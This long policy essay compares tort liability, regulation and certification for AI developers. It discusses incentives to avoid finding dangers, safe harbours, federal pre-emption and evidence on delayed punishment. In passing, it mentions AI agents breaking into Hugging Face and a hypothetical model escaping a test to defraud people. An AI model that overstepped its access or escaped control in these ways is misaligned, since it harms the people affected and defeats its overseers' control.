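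The combined cost of testing and harm is lowest, at $90 million, when the dangerous model gets full tests and the safer one gets basic tests. Suppose that victims recover only 40% of their losses because many never sue. Under liability alone, the company with the dangerous model runs full tests, but the other runs none, because $10 million of basic tests would save it only $8 million in damages. The total rises to $100 million. If there is no liability and the regulator has to set one rule for both companies, its best option is to require full tests from both, which raises the total to $116 million because most of the testing of the safer model is wasted. Requiring basic tests from both companies and keeping liability brings the total back to $90 million.

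The answer changes if victims recover only 20% of their losses. The maker of the dangerous model would then run only the basic tests, and the combination would cost $140 million. The regulator should now require full tests from both companies, even though this wastes money on the safer model. The case for strict rules is therefore much stronger for harms that victims can rarely trace or that companies could not pay for.

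In May 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that, if forced to choose, they would probably prefer regulation to liability. That September, Ramakrishnan was keener on liability, arguing in the Wall Street Journal that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were emerging and that liability alone was "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

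### Why a company might prefer not to know

Liability can give a company a reason not to investigate whether its chatbot is harming users. If the company investigates and finds harm, its findings can help plaintiffs prove that the chatbot causes this kind of injury and that the company knew. Proof that it knew can lead to punitive damages as well as compensation. If the company does not investigate, plaintiffs may be unable to prove either point. A company that has already found something worrying has a similar reason not to study the danger further or tell anyone.

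Suppose a chatbot has already done $500 million of damage and will do another $1 billion if the company leaves it alone. Without an investigation, the victims have a 20% chance of winning in court, so the company expects to pay $100 million for the past harm and $200 million for the future harm. If the company investigates and fixes the fault, it prevents the future harm. But the victims' chance of winning over the past harm rises to 60%, and punitive damages double the award to $1 billion, so the company expects to pay $600 million. Investigating and fixing the fault would therefore spare users $1 billion of harm but double the company's expected liability from $300 million to $600 million.

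The incentive to avoid testing should be weaker before release, when the company can fix a fault before it harms anyone and can later use the tests to show that it was careful. But some dangers have no known fix, and a company that finds one must either hold the model back or release it with records proving it knew about the danger.

Ramakrishnan acknowledges that companies would have some of these incentives even if nobody could sue them, because bad test results also frighten customers. He thinks the problem is worse in AI than in most industries. US regulators can require tests of chemicals and order recalls of cars, which gives those manufacturers a reason to look for dangers. California and New York now require large AI developers to publish safety protocols, but Ramakrishnan still considers regulation of AI development "anemic". The public also relies more on AI companies than on most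 others to discover what their products can do.

Strict liability would solve only part of this. Evidence of carelessness could still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering, and plaintiffs would still have to prove that the company's model caused their injury. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer releasing a model that could help hackers. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can log how people use it, and those logs may connect the model to an attack. If it lets anyone download the model, victims will find it harder to show that the hackers used it, so the more dangerous release is easier to defend in court. Under negligence, the company at least has to worry that a jury will call that release careless, which it would not have to worry about under strict liability.

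### Evidence that companies avoid finding dangers

Evidence that companies behave this way is thin. Ramakrishnan relies mainly on toxic-chemical litigation and cites two law review articles from 1997. Margaret Berger explained why a corporation might rationally decide against testing and disclosure, and Wendy Wagner described how requiring plaintiffs to prove causation encourages manufacturers to remain ignorant of their products' risks. These are good reasons to expect the behaviour, but they do not show how common it is, or how much of it comes from fear of lawsuits rather than fear of losing customers.

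Recent disclosures by AI companies are hard to interpret. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). That does not look like avoidance, but a general warning is much less useful to a plaintiff than a test showing that a particular model is unsafe, and a company selling shares has a separate legal reason to warn investors. In the same document, Anthropic said that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). So the company does expect its openness about safety to harm it, though the harm it describes there is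 political.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has been investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of previously secret security incidents (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The agency demanded documents about recent safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Other developers could conclude that admitting an incident is dangerous, or that hiding one is. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to the secrecy, but so may embarrassment or a wish not to help hackers.

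### Gambling for resurrection

Economists have a name for the bigger risks that a company may take when it faces a ruinous judgment: "gambling for resurrection".

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could rush out a new system, with a 1-in-5 chance of becoming worth $240 billion and a 4-in-5 chance of becoming worthless. On average the gamble is worth $48 billion, so the company declines. Then one of its existing models causes a disaster, and its lawyers estimate a 90% chance of a $200 billion judgment. If the company stays cautious, its owners have only a 10% chance of keeping their $50 billion, so their stake is worth $5 billion. If it rushes and succeeds, they will have $40 billion left after paying the judgment, or the full $240 billion if the company wins in court. The gamble is now worth $12 billion to them, so the company takes it.

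The rushed system might cause another disaster, but this barely affects the decision, because the new victims would be suing a company that had probably already lost everything.

Ramakrishnan worries about this because the leading developers are already racing to build AI far more capable than humans, and one in financial trouble might race faster. The prospect of a government rescue might not remove the temptation to do so, since executives could still lose their money, status and power if the company failed. Negligence liability would reduce the temptation somewhat, because a company that might still win its case has more to lose, and a jury would think badly of one that had behaved recklessly while awaiting trial.

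This danger is hypothetical for now, because the wrongful-death suits against OpenAI are far too small to ruin it. The temptation would arise only after a catastrophe or something close to one, when another reckless release could do the most damage. The company's existing debt to its victims could not prevent that release, but an official could if they had the power to suspend the company's riskiest work.

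### Making ignorance expensive

Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that might correct these incentives. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or had not made reasonable efforts to do so. It could also pay extra if it had not employed competent, independent outsiders to look regularly for that kind of danger. His proposed personal liability for officers and directors could also apply after a catastrophe if the company had not taken a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that might well have prevented it.

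In the chatbot example, the company expects to pay $300 million if it does not investigate and $600 million if it does. Doubling the damages for companies that fail to investigate would make the two costs equal, and any larger increase would give the company a reason to investigate. But if its ignorance left the victims with only a 10% chance of winning, the damages would have to more than quadruple, because the company pays the extra only if it loses, and not investigating makes losing less likely.

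Personal liability is harder for executives to ignore because it threatens the people who make the decisions. But an executive's fortune is tiny compared with the cost of a catastrophe, and an executive who already expects to lose that fortune has little more to fear from a second catastrophe. The threat of personal ruin could even make executives more tempted to gamble.

Independent testers may also have conflicts of interest. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the best-known testing organisations and still largely staff them. Many of these former employees probably still have a financial stake in their old employers. The testers also depend on the companies' goodwill for access to the models. A legislature could make that access compulsory, but this would itself be regulation before harm occurs.

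Ramakrishnan thinks these laws are worth considering but unlikely to be enough, because any exposure to liability makes evidence of harm costly to the company that finds it. This matters most for frontier AI, where the dangers are new and the damage may be more than any company could pay for. He would therefore keep lawsuits and penalties, but also have the law require developers to investigate and reduce the risks they create, and let officials or independent experts check that they do so before anyone is hurt.

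### Whether companies already fear disaster enough

Some critics think liability would make little difference because large companies already fear an AI disaster. If a model did $1 billion of damage, its maker could lose customers, investors and political support even if nobody sued. These critics argue that the threat of a court judgment would add little to that fear, and that compulsory insurance would be an indirect form of licensing.

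This is plausible for a scandal that everyone would trace to one company. But the company may still not be careful enough, since most of the losses in a catastrophe would fall on other people. Oxford Law Blogs argues that frontier companies still invest too little in safety, partly because they are racing one another. Trout considers a possible "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. If such an accident damaged the whole industry's reputation, the company that took the risk would bear only part of the loss.

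The critics' view does not support regulation either, because if companies were already afraid enough to be careful, they would not need inspectors. The damage to a company's reputation may also depend on lawsuits revealing what it did.

### What the defenders of liability reply

Lawsuits can uncover information that a company would rather keep private. A plaintiff who has to prove negligence has a strong reason to look for internal warnings and rejected precautions. Ramakrishnan makes this point and cites evidence that private lawyers' investigations have helped to start car recalls. He adds that the first suits over chatbots look promising as a source of such information. The parents of Adam Raine, the teenager whose death led to the suit over GPT-4o, allege that OpenAI's chief executive personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing.

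The car recalls are better evidence than the Raine family's lawsuit, which did not uncover GPT-4o's shortened testing. The press had reported it in 2024, a year before the family sued. When plaintiffs succeed in extracting documents, companies also have more reason to keep few of them.

Defenders can also answer that negligence law rewards developers for care they can show a jury. In the Raine case, for example, OpenAI told the court that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for users' mental health, that the model had passed, and that it had published the results. But negligence law rewards tests that a model passes much more than an open-ended search for new dangers, which is the kind of research Ramakrishnan most wants.

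Regulators lack information too. Weil expects even capable officials to make some rules too strict and others too lax, and expects companies facing full liability to adopt the obviously worthwhile precautions even without rules requiring them. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that companies may also find it easier to influence one agency than courts in many states.

These are serious objections to an agency that tells developers how to build their models, but they are weaker against requiring developers to look for dangers, report them and let outsiders check. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call this approach "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. They favour publishing more about safety testing, protecting whistleblowers, and giving outside evaluators legal protection for their work. Companies would still supply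 much of the information, but outsiders could test whether it was true.

Even this would not remove the incentive that worries Ramakrishnan. A company that must report what it finds still does better in court if it finds less, so it may choose easy tests. To prevent that, the inspectors would have to choose some of the tests themselves, which would require much of the expertise that Weil thinks they lack.

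## The case for limiting liability

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about strict liability, but both want AI companies to be liable for harm they carelessly cause. Other writers would protect the companies from some of those lawsuits, or stop states from writing new AI rules. They think courts are bad at putting a price on AI harms, and that the public loses useful products when courts get it wrong.

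### When liability discourages too much

Ramakrishnan's worry about medical answers applies to almost anything an AI company sells. Suppose a new feature would be worth $500 million to its users, who would pay the company $50 million for it. Criminals would also use it to do $80 million of harm, however carefully the company built it. On balance, the feature would make the public $420 million better off. But a company that had to pay for all the harm would lose $30 million on the feature and so would not offer it, a result economists call over-deterrence.

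A negligence rule avoids this problem if courts judge care correctly. But a jury learns that somebody was hurt before it considers whether the company should have foreseen it. If testers raised 200 concerns before a launch and one of them later proved right, the jury will hear mostly about that one. The trial may also take place years after the launch, when there are better safety methods that make the old ones look careless.

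Hindsight in judging liability can make companies pay more while giving them less reason to be careful. Suppose an injured user sues for $100 million, and a careful company would lose 10% of such cases while a careless one would lose 70%. Being careful saves $60 million on average. If hindsight raises those figures to 40% and 80%, being careful saves only $40 million. The careful company also expects to pay $40 million instead of $10 million, so its safest choice may be not to offer the product.

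In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) makes the fullest case against relying on lawsuits to govern frontier developers. American courts made it much easier to sue manufacturers in the 1960s. Ball writes that by the 1980s, makers of vaccines and aircraft, day-care providers and even town governments were struggling to afford insurance, and some could not get it at all. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Most cases settle or fail before trial, so they produce few precedents from which other companies could learn what the law requires. Only about half of the money defendants pay reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal scheme for compensating vaccine injuries.

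Ball acknowledges that later reforms, such as caps on punitive damages, made the system more predictable. The figure on victims' share is evidence against lawsuits as a way to compensate people, but not as a deterrent, because a company that pays $100 million loses the same amount whether the money goes to victims or to lawyers.

Small companies may suffer most, since a lawsuit that costs $5 million to defend is trivial for Google but could put a start-up out of business. On the other hand, plaintiffs prefer to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it had to do with the harm. Ball argues that lawsuits may punish the wrong company, but the example also suggests that the small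 company will often escape liability.

### Misuse by customers

Ball mainly objects to making developers pay when their customers misuse a model. Victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company for carrying the call. Someone could sue an electricity company whose badly maintained power line started a fire, but not one whose customer used electricity to commit a crime. Ball expects AI to become as basic to the economy as electricity, and thinks no company could pay for all the harm people do with it.

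Negligence law usually limits liability to harms a company could reasonably have foreseen. Ball doubts this limit would work for a product that imitates human intelligence, because people use intelligence in everything they do, including every crime. He also thinks any liability rule would in practice be close to strict liability for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A plaintiff could always argue that the developer would have kept more control by running the model on its own servers.

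The comparison with phones and electricity is only partly convincing. A chatbot may write a fraudster's words rather than just carry them as a phone company does, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball notes that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. Their history therefore supports replacing liability with oversight, as Ball proposes, but gives little support to removing liability without adding oversight.

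He would leave companies liable for what their own systems do without a customer's involvement. If a model escaped from a test and started defrauding people, its developer should face a lawsuit. Under this rule, OpenAI would be liable for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Certification in exchange for protection

Under Ball's plan, a legislature would set up a government commission to license private certifying bodies. Each body would need technical and legal expertise and would have to show its independence from the AI industry. It would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could then choose a certifier, prove that it met the standards, and undergo an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue it in tort over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.

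Ball leaves the content of the standards to the certifiers because he wants them to compete and experiment. He lists work that oversight of frontier AI should encourage, including checking training data for security weaknesses, making models harder to trick into ignoring their safeguards, watching for illicit requests, and letting the government test models for national security risks before release.

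A developer would lose its protection in any case where it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, which means far more careless than ordinary negligence requires. Its certifier could also withdraw the certificate, and with it the protection, if the developer stopped following the standards. If the certifier was negligent, for example by ignoring violations, the commission could cancel its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection at once. Ball includes this last rule to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier.

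The protection would not cover claims under consumer protection or civil rights statutes. Ball also offers weaker versions, in which the protection could stop at a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million, or a court could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proves otherwise.

### Whether the safe harbour defeats its purpose

Ball's plan would shield certified developers from lawsuits over misuse, so it depends on developers fearing those lawsuits enough to join. A developer that expects to pay $200 million in damages would save money by getting certified for $30 million. If cases are so slow and hard to prove that it expects to pay only $20 million, it would stay out.

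Once a developer has joined a certification scheme, most of the pressure to add further safeguards has to come from its certifier. Suppose another safeguard would cost $10 million and prevent $50 million in losses from misuse, and that victims normally recover 40% of their losses. Without certification, the developer would add the safeguard because doing so would save it $20 million in damages. With certification, the developer would save nothing in damages unless the certifier required the safeguard. Weil sees this weakness in rulebooks, although a certifier could probably update its standards faster than a government agency could.

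The exception for gross negligence preserves some of the threat of liability, but plaintiffs would need stronger evidence from inside the company than they do now. Lawyers would also fight over what counts as misuse. When a teenager dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, the parents will say the product was defective, and the company will have a strong reason to say the teenager misused it.

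Victims could also go uncompensated, because the person who misused the model may be impossible to find or unable to pay. The vaccine scheme that Ball praises compensates injured people as well as protecting manufacturers, but his own plan has no compensation fund. His version with a presumption of reasonable care seems better than the full safe harbour, because it rewards certification while still letting a victim with good evidence win. Ball warns that some companies might not consider the presumption enough of a reward.

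### Who checks the certifiers

In Ball's plan, the commission audits each certifier periodically before renewing its licence. The certifiers would still depend on developers choosing them, and their staff could have the same financial ties to AI companies as today's independent testers. Ball suggests making staff sell any shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and limiting how many such employees a certifier can hire.

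Cancelling a certifier's licence might be too drastic a punishment to use. If one body certified most of the leading developers, cancelling its licence over one company's misconduct would expose all of them to lawsuits, including those that had behaved well. The commission might reasonably hesitate to do this, and a certifier that knew this would be less afraid of losing its licence.

Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, is stricter. It would require the largest developers to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months, sending each report to the department and the developer at the same time. The department could order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on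 whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

These rules answer some of the objections to Ball's plan, because developers could not opt out and officials could test a verifier's work without cancelling its licence. Developers would get no safe harbour in return, judging by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), but verifiers would get one. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. That may persuade more organisations to do the work, but it leaves the government as almost the only check on a careless verifier.

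### A moratorium on state rules

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, supported a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations that the House of Representatives included in its 2025 budget bill. As Weil recounts the argument, Frazier feared that companies would have to follow dozens of different and often ambiguous liability rules, which would slow innovation and hurt small developers most. He thought it too early to apply existing tort law to AI, because people had not yet settled what to expect of the technology. He also doubted that judges and state governments had the expertise to enforce liability consistently.

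Weil replies that liability rules conflict much less than regulations do. Two states might require different safety tests, but strict liability requires no particular test, so a company has the same reason to be careful in every state. The basic principles of negligence are also similar across the country. On expertise, Weil again answers that liability relies on what companies know.

He is right that a company can obey fifty states' liability rules at once, though it may pay more for the same injury in one state than in another. His answer on expertise works better for strict liability than for negligence, where a judge or jury still has to decide what a careful developer would have done. Some lawsuits also seek court orders as well as money. If Florida's attorney general persuades a judge to halt OpenAI's development of new models, users in the other 49 states will be affected too.

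Weil accepts that there is a case for one national set of liability rules. His main objection to the moratorium is that it would have suspended the states' rules without replacing them, and he saw little reason to trust Congress to fill the gap. He also considers the danger to innovation overstated, because AI would remain very profitable even if developers paid for the harm it caused. That is plausible for the industry as a whole, but liability could still lead a company to drop a feature that is valuable to the public but barely profitable.

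Ball's position changed during 2025. His later draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), contains no safe harbour and describes tort law as "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to a fast-changing technology. For three years, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on how developers build and release models, but only in four areas, including algorithmic discrimination and mental health, and ordinary lawsuits would continue. So one can share Frazier's dislike of a patchwork of state regulations and still want courts to hold developers liable.

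### Federal pre-emption in late 2026

Federal law can pre-empt, or override, state law. Congress did not pass the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but by November 2025 House Republican leaders were reportedly considering the annual defence bill as another way to pre-empt them, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*.

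President Trump then acted without Congress. A December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC disputes the legal authority for both moves. Colorado, facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, replaced its law with a weaker one before any court ruled.

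Congress has considered narrower proposals. A bipartisan draft in June would have pre-empted state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, reworked part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Its targets include California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. It would preserve generally applicable laws, which should include ordinary negligence. A state law like Rhode Island's proposed strict liability rule also seems to fall outside the three areas the act covers.

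In November Trahan went further and called for "floor" pre-emption, which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which improves the prospects of floor pre-emption. For now, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws, and people can still sue developers under state tort law.

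Those who would rely on liability, those who prefer inspection and those who would limit liability disagree in large part about facts. Weil's argument depends on companies caring today about damages they may pay years from now, so it matters how much delay weakens the threat, if at all. It also matters whether a distant court that seldom acts can deter anyone. Ball's objections would be much weaker if lawsuits and fines had clearly made companies in other industries more careful. If lawsuits and fines had not done so, the case for inspectors would be stronger. All of these writers' proposals, including Ball's exception for gross negligence, require that reliable evidence of a company's conduct still exist when somebody hears the case.

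## Does delay weaken deterrence?

The idea that punishment works better when it comes quickly is as old as deterrence theory. In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), Beccaria argued that the sooner a punishment follows a crime, the "more just and useful" it will be. He thought it more just because a quick trial spares the accused the torment of uncertainty, and more useful because people come to see the penalty as the unavoidable effect of the crime, so the thought of one brings the other to mind.

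Beccaria thought punishment should be prompt because most people act on the nearest and most familiar associations. He made an exception for people who habitually compare many things before reaching a conclusion. A company that consults its lawyers before setting a launch date is closer to the exception, so his argument for speed applies to it only weakly.

Most scholars still think swift punishment helps deter offenders, though many know of little or no evidence for it. *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024) reports a survey of researchers who had published on crime in leading journals. Of those who answered, 48% thought swiftness played a major role in deterrence and 24% thought it played a minor one. But 35% knew of no evidence on the question, and another 22% called the evidence scarce.

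### Speeding tickets in a Czech town

Dušek and Traxler then tested the idea in Říčany, a town near Prague where cameras recorded the speed of every passing car, so they could compare how people drove before and after a first ticket. The fine was about $40.

Their first sample, of 14,250 tickets, came from the system's chaotic early months. The town could not send tickets from a camera until the police had approved it, and the approvals arrived weeks apart. In March 2015 a fifth camera began catching so many drivers that the typical delay rose from 5 days to 90. Drivers caught in the same month could therefore get their tickets at very different times for reasons unrelated to them. For the second sample, of 11,250 tickets, the researchers changed the clerks' software to put each day's offences in random order. Some tickets went out within four days, and the rest were delayed, typically by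 two to four weeks.

Before getting a speeding ticket, drivers in one study broke the speed limit on about a quarter of their trips. Afterwards that share fell by between 34% and 44%, and it stayed down for the 24 weeks the study tracked. A ticket that came three months late reduced speeding as much as one that came within four weeks, and in the randomised sample the fastest tickets reduced speeding no more than slower ones.

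The scholars in the survey had expected delay to weaken the effect. The researchers told them that a ticket sent after one or two weeks cut the speeding rate by 10 percentage points. On average, the scholars predicted a cut of about 16 points for a ticket sent within four days and about 7 points for one sent after four to eight weeks. The results are precise enough to rule out a loss that large from delay.

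Delay did affect whether drivers paid on time. About 72% did so when the town sent the ticket between five days and four weeks after the offence. Delays of one to three months lowered that rate by 5 to 7 percentage points, a relative drop of 7% to 9%. Some evidence also suggested that drivers paid more often when the town sent the ticket the day after the offence.

In Dušek and Traxler's account, a driver who gets a ticket learns that the town enforces the speed limit, whether the ticket is prompt or late. But drivers learn little from the ticket about what happens to people who ignore it. They have to guess, and a ticket that arrives two months late suggests to them that the office is badly run and may never pursue the fine. The payment data fit this explanation. Drivers were less likely to pay once the delay passed about three weeks, but longer delays did not reduce payment further. If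 drivers had been counting on the one-year time limit for collecting fines, payment should have kept falling as the delay grew.

An AI company deciding whether to skip some tests is arguably more like the driver deciding whether to pay. It knows that courts exist, but it may doubt that anyone will pursue a case to the end. If it watches a case against a rival go nowhere for years, it may conclude that the chance of a penalty is lower than it thought. But a company's lawyers learn less from a delay than a driver does, because they know that even well-run cases can take years.

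### Delay and dread in the laboratory

*Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, 2020) separated the wait to find out whether one has been caught from the wait for the punishment itself. In the experiment, 296 people at a Harvard laboratory guessed which of 32 cards a computer had drawn. A correct guess earned $1 and a wrong one 40 cents. Players had four chances to cheat and collect the full dollar, at some cost to a charity. A cheater had a 25% chance of getting caught, which meant paying a $1 fine and sitting out a round.

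| When cheaters learned the result | When punishment followed | Share of opportunities on which players cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | In the next round | 38.2% |
| Immediately | After two more rounds | 53.2% |
| After two rounds | In the next round | 50.4% |
| After two rounds | After two more rounds | 37.5% |

The fastest and slowest systems worked about equally well, and both seemed to work better than the two in between, though the comparisons with the third group were only marginally significant.

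This result is hard to explain. The slowest system should have deterred least if people care less about later penalties, or the fastest if they dread a penalty more the longer they wait for it. Buckenmaier and colleagues suggest that a long wait combined with uncertainty may create enough dread to deter people, but they did not predict this pattern, and another experiment would need to confirm it. The session also took only about 45 minutes, and everyone received their money at the end, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people discount a fine that is years away.

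Waiting for a sanction may be unpleasant in itself. Jaynes and Wilson (2022), in *Dreading delayed punishment*, suggest that people prefer to get it over with. For a company, the nearest equivalent may be an investigation that never closes. According to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), which covers corporate law, the US Securities and Exchange Commission can in practice regulate companies by leaving investigations unresolved, without making a rule or winning a case. This could restrain an AI company that needs to reassure investors. But the pressure begins only once an investigation opens, so it adds little deterrence for decisions that no official knows about.

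### The HOPE probation programme

The best-known attempt to use swift punishment began in Hawaii in 2004. Under a programme called HOPE, people on probation took frequent random drug tests, and anyone who failed one or missed an appointment quickly went to jail, usually for a few days. *The Impact of Hawaii's HOPE Program on Drug Use, Crime and Recidivism* (Pew Center on the States, 2010) reported that in an early randomised trial, people assigned to HOPE were 55% less likely than others on probation to be arrested for a new crime and 72% less likely to use drugs. By January 2015, 28 US states were using HOPE or something like it, according to the website Straight Talk on Evidence.

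Then a larger trial failed to reproduce the results. In *Outcome findings from the HOPE demonstration field experiment*, Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned more than 1,500 people in four mainland counties to HOPE or ordinary probation. HOPE did not significantly reduce arrests, except for drug arrests in one county. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that rates such programmes, now lists this version of HOPE as "Ineffective".

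All four counties followed most of the original design, though not all held hearings quickly, so poor execution probably does not explain the failure. The original result also lasted, at least partly, as *A Hopeful Approach* (2017), a summary of the research, notes that people in the Hawaii programme were still returning to prison less often after 76 months. The programme may have depended on something particular to Hawaii.

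In the mainland trial, people on HOPE were less likely to fail a drug test at the 12-month follow-up, which suggests that the programme changed the behaviour it monitored most closely. They also had more recorded probation violations, perhaps because officers watched them more closely.

Even if HOPE had clearly succeeded, it would have shown little about the effect of speed. Dušek and Traxler point out that the program changed the certainty and severity of punishment as well as its swiftness. A probationer who stopped using drugs may have done so because the tests were frequent, and might have stopped even if jail had come a month after a failed test.

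Other studies have similar problems. Dušek and Traxler cite research that found more crime in Italian regions with slower courts, but those regions may differ in many other ways. When Denmark shortened the wait between charging young offenders and imprisoning them, reoffending rose, but the change also meant that they left prison younger, at an age when people commit more crime. A Czech reform that sped up criminal procedure had only weak effects on burglary and embezzlement. Embezzlement is the closest of these offences to corporate misconduct, so the result gives little reason to expect faster courts to deter such misconduct much.

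### What carries over to AI companies

The Czech study is the most reliable of these, but a speeding ticket differs from a lawsuit against an AI company in almost every way that matters here. The fines were small, the delays lasted weeks, and the cameras caught nearly everyone who drove fast enough to be fined. The study also covered only drivers who had already been caught, so it doesn't show whether a company that has never faced a penalty would find a distant one harder to imagine.

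The study's three-month delay was also too short for discounting to have much effect. Even someone who discounts the future at 25% a year would weigh a $40 fine due in three months as if it were about $38 today, but would weigh a fine due in five years at only about a third of its amount. Finding no effect from a three-month delay is therefore consistent with a large effect from a five-year one.

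Delay could weaken deterrence in three ways, each with a different remedy. A company may care less about money it will lose later, the evidence may disappear, and the harm may continue until somebody acts.

### Discounting, and who still has to pay

In the early-launch example, the impatient company, which discounts at 25% a year, valued an expected penalty of $300 million at $98 million, slightly less than its $100 million gain.

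Interest can cancel much of this effect. In many places, courts add interest to compensation to cover the time a victim has waited. If the expected $300 million grows at 10% a year, it reaches about $483 million after five years. To the impatient company, that is worth about $158 million today, so it now has a reason to wait and test. A company that discounts at 10% would gain nothing from the delay. But courts generally do not add interest for the years before judgment to punitive damages or fines, so delay still weakens the penalties whose main purpose is to deter.

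Delay may also make people want to punish more. Scientific American's *Why Delays in Delivering Justice Lead to Harsher Sentencing* describes experiments in which participants chose harsher punishments after longer delays because they felt that the wrongdoer had unfairly enjoyed the extra time. They did so even when a court backlog had caused the delay. If juries react the same way, a company that drags out a case could face a larger award, though the experiments do not show how much larger.

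Higher awards and interest would do little to deter an executive who has left by the time the company pays. Suppose an early launch raises the value of an executive's shares by $5 million, and there is a 0.3 chance of a judgment in five years that would lower it by $20 million. An executive who had to keep the shares would expect to lose $6 million from the judgment, more than the launch would gain, and so would prefer to delay. One who can sell after two years keeps the $5 million and leaves any loss to whoever bought the shares.

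If the buyers knew about the skipped tests, they would expect a judgment and pay less for the shares, so the executive would lose money almost at once. But buyers usually cannot know what happened inside the company before a launch. Requiring executives to hold their shares for longer would help, as would the personal liability that Ramakrishnan suggests, since it could still apply after they leave.

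Individuals may not discount penalties heavily. Dušek and Traxler cite two studies in which offenders cared much less about the future than other people did, but Buckenmaier and colleagues note that people usually discount losses less than gains, and that some may not discount losses at all. Companies are more predictable because they routinely discount future costs when they plan investments.

### Lost evidence

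Delay also makes cases harder to prove, and the best measurement of this comes from police work. *The effect of police response time on crime clearance rates* (Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier, 2018) compared neighbouring addresses in Greater Manchester on opposite sides of a police boundary, where officers had farther to travel to one than to the other. When the police took 10% longer to arrive, their chance of solving the crime fell by 4.7 percentage points. One likely reason is that victims and witnesses were less often able to name a suspect.

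A lawsuit against an AI company doesn't depend on officers arriving within minutes, so those figures don't apply to it directly. But evidence is also lost over years. R Street Institute's *The Cost of Criminal Case Delays and State-Tested Solutions* notes that witnesses forget details or disappear while a criminal case continues. At an AI company, an engineer who objected to a launch may move to a rival, and the company may replace the model or delete its logs before anyone asks for them.

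If lost evidence cuts the chance of proving a case by a tenth each year, the chance after five years is about 59% of what it was. For a company that discounts at 10%, the threat in the early-launch example then drops from $186 million to $110 million, barely more than the gain from launching. This has the same effect as raising the company's discount rate to about 22%.

Interest on damages would make up for the effect of delay only if courts set it far above the company's ordinary discount rate, and that would punish careful defendants along with careless ones. Preserving the evidence is a better remedy. If a company has to save its test results and internal objections when it makes a decision, a case that takes five years can be nearly as strong as one that takes a year.

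Delay can also help plaintiffs. A dozen similar deaths after conversations with a chatbot may reveal a fault, even if the first looked like a coincidence. Former employees may also speak more freely once they no longer depend on the company. But this new evidence is more likely to show that a product was dangerous than what its maker knew at launch, which negligence cases often depend on.

### Harm that continues in the meantime

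The Czech study's strongest argument for sending tickets quickly is that drivers slowed down only after the ticket arrived. A driver whose ticket took three months therefore spent those three months speeding at the old rate. Faster tickets made the roads safer sooner, even though each ticket's effect was no larger.

Delay could do much more harm in the case of AI. Suppose a fault in a chatbot does $100 million of damage a year, and the company fixes it only when it loses in court. If the ruling takes five years instead of one, the damage rises from $100 million to $500 million. Other developers may also copy the practice before a court decides whether it is lawful. Making the company pay for all of the harm compensates the victims but does not undo their injuries.

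A late ruling may also be about a product that no longer exists. A Czech driver who got a late ticket could apply its lesson on the same road the next morning, but the Canadian privacy findings about ChatGPT came after OpenAI had moved on to newer models. Such findings can still establish general duties, such as how a company may collect personal data, but they are less useful for correcting a safety test designed for an older model.

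A legal case can prevent harm before it ends. A company may fix a fault as soon as somebody complains, and a judge can order it to stop a practice while the case continues. Both depend on someone outside the company knowing about the problem.

### Short AI timelines

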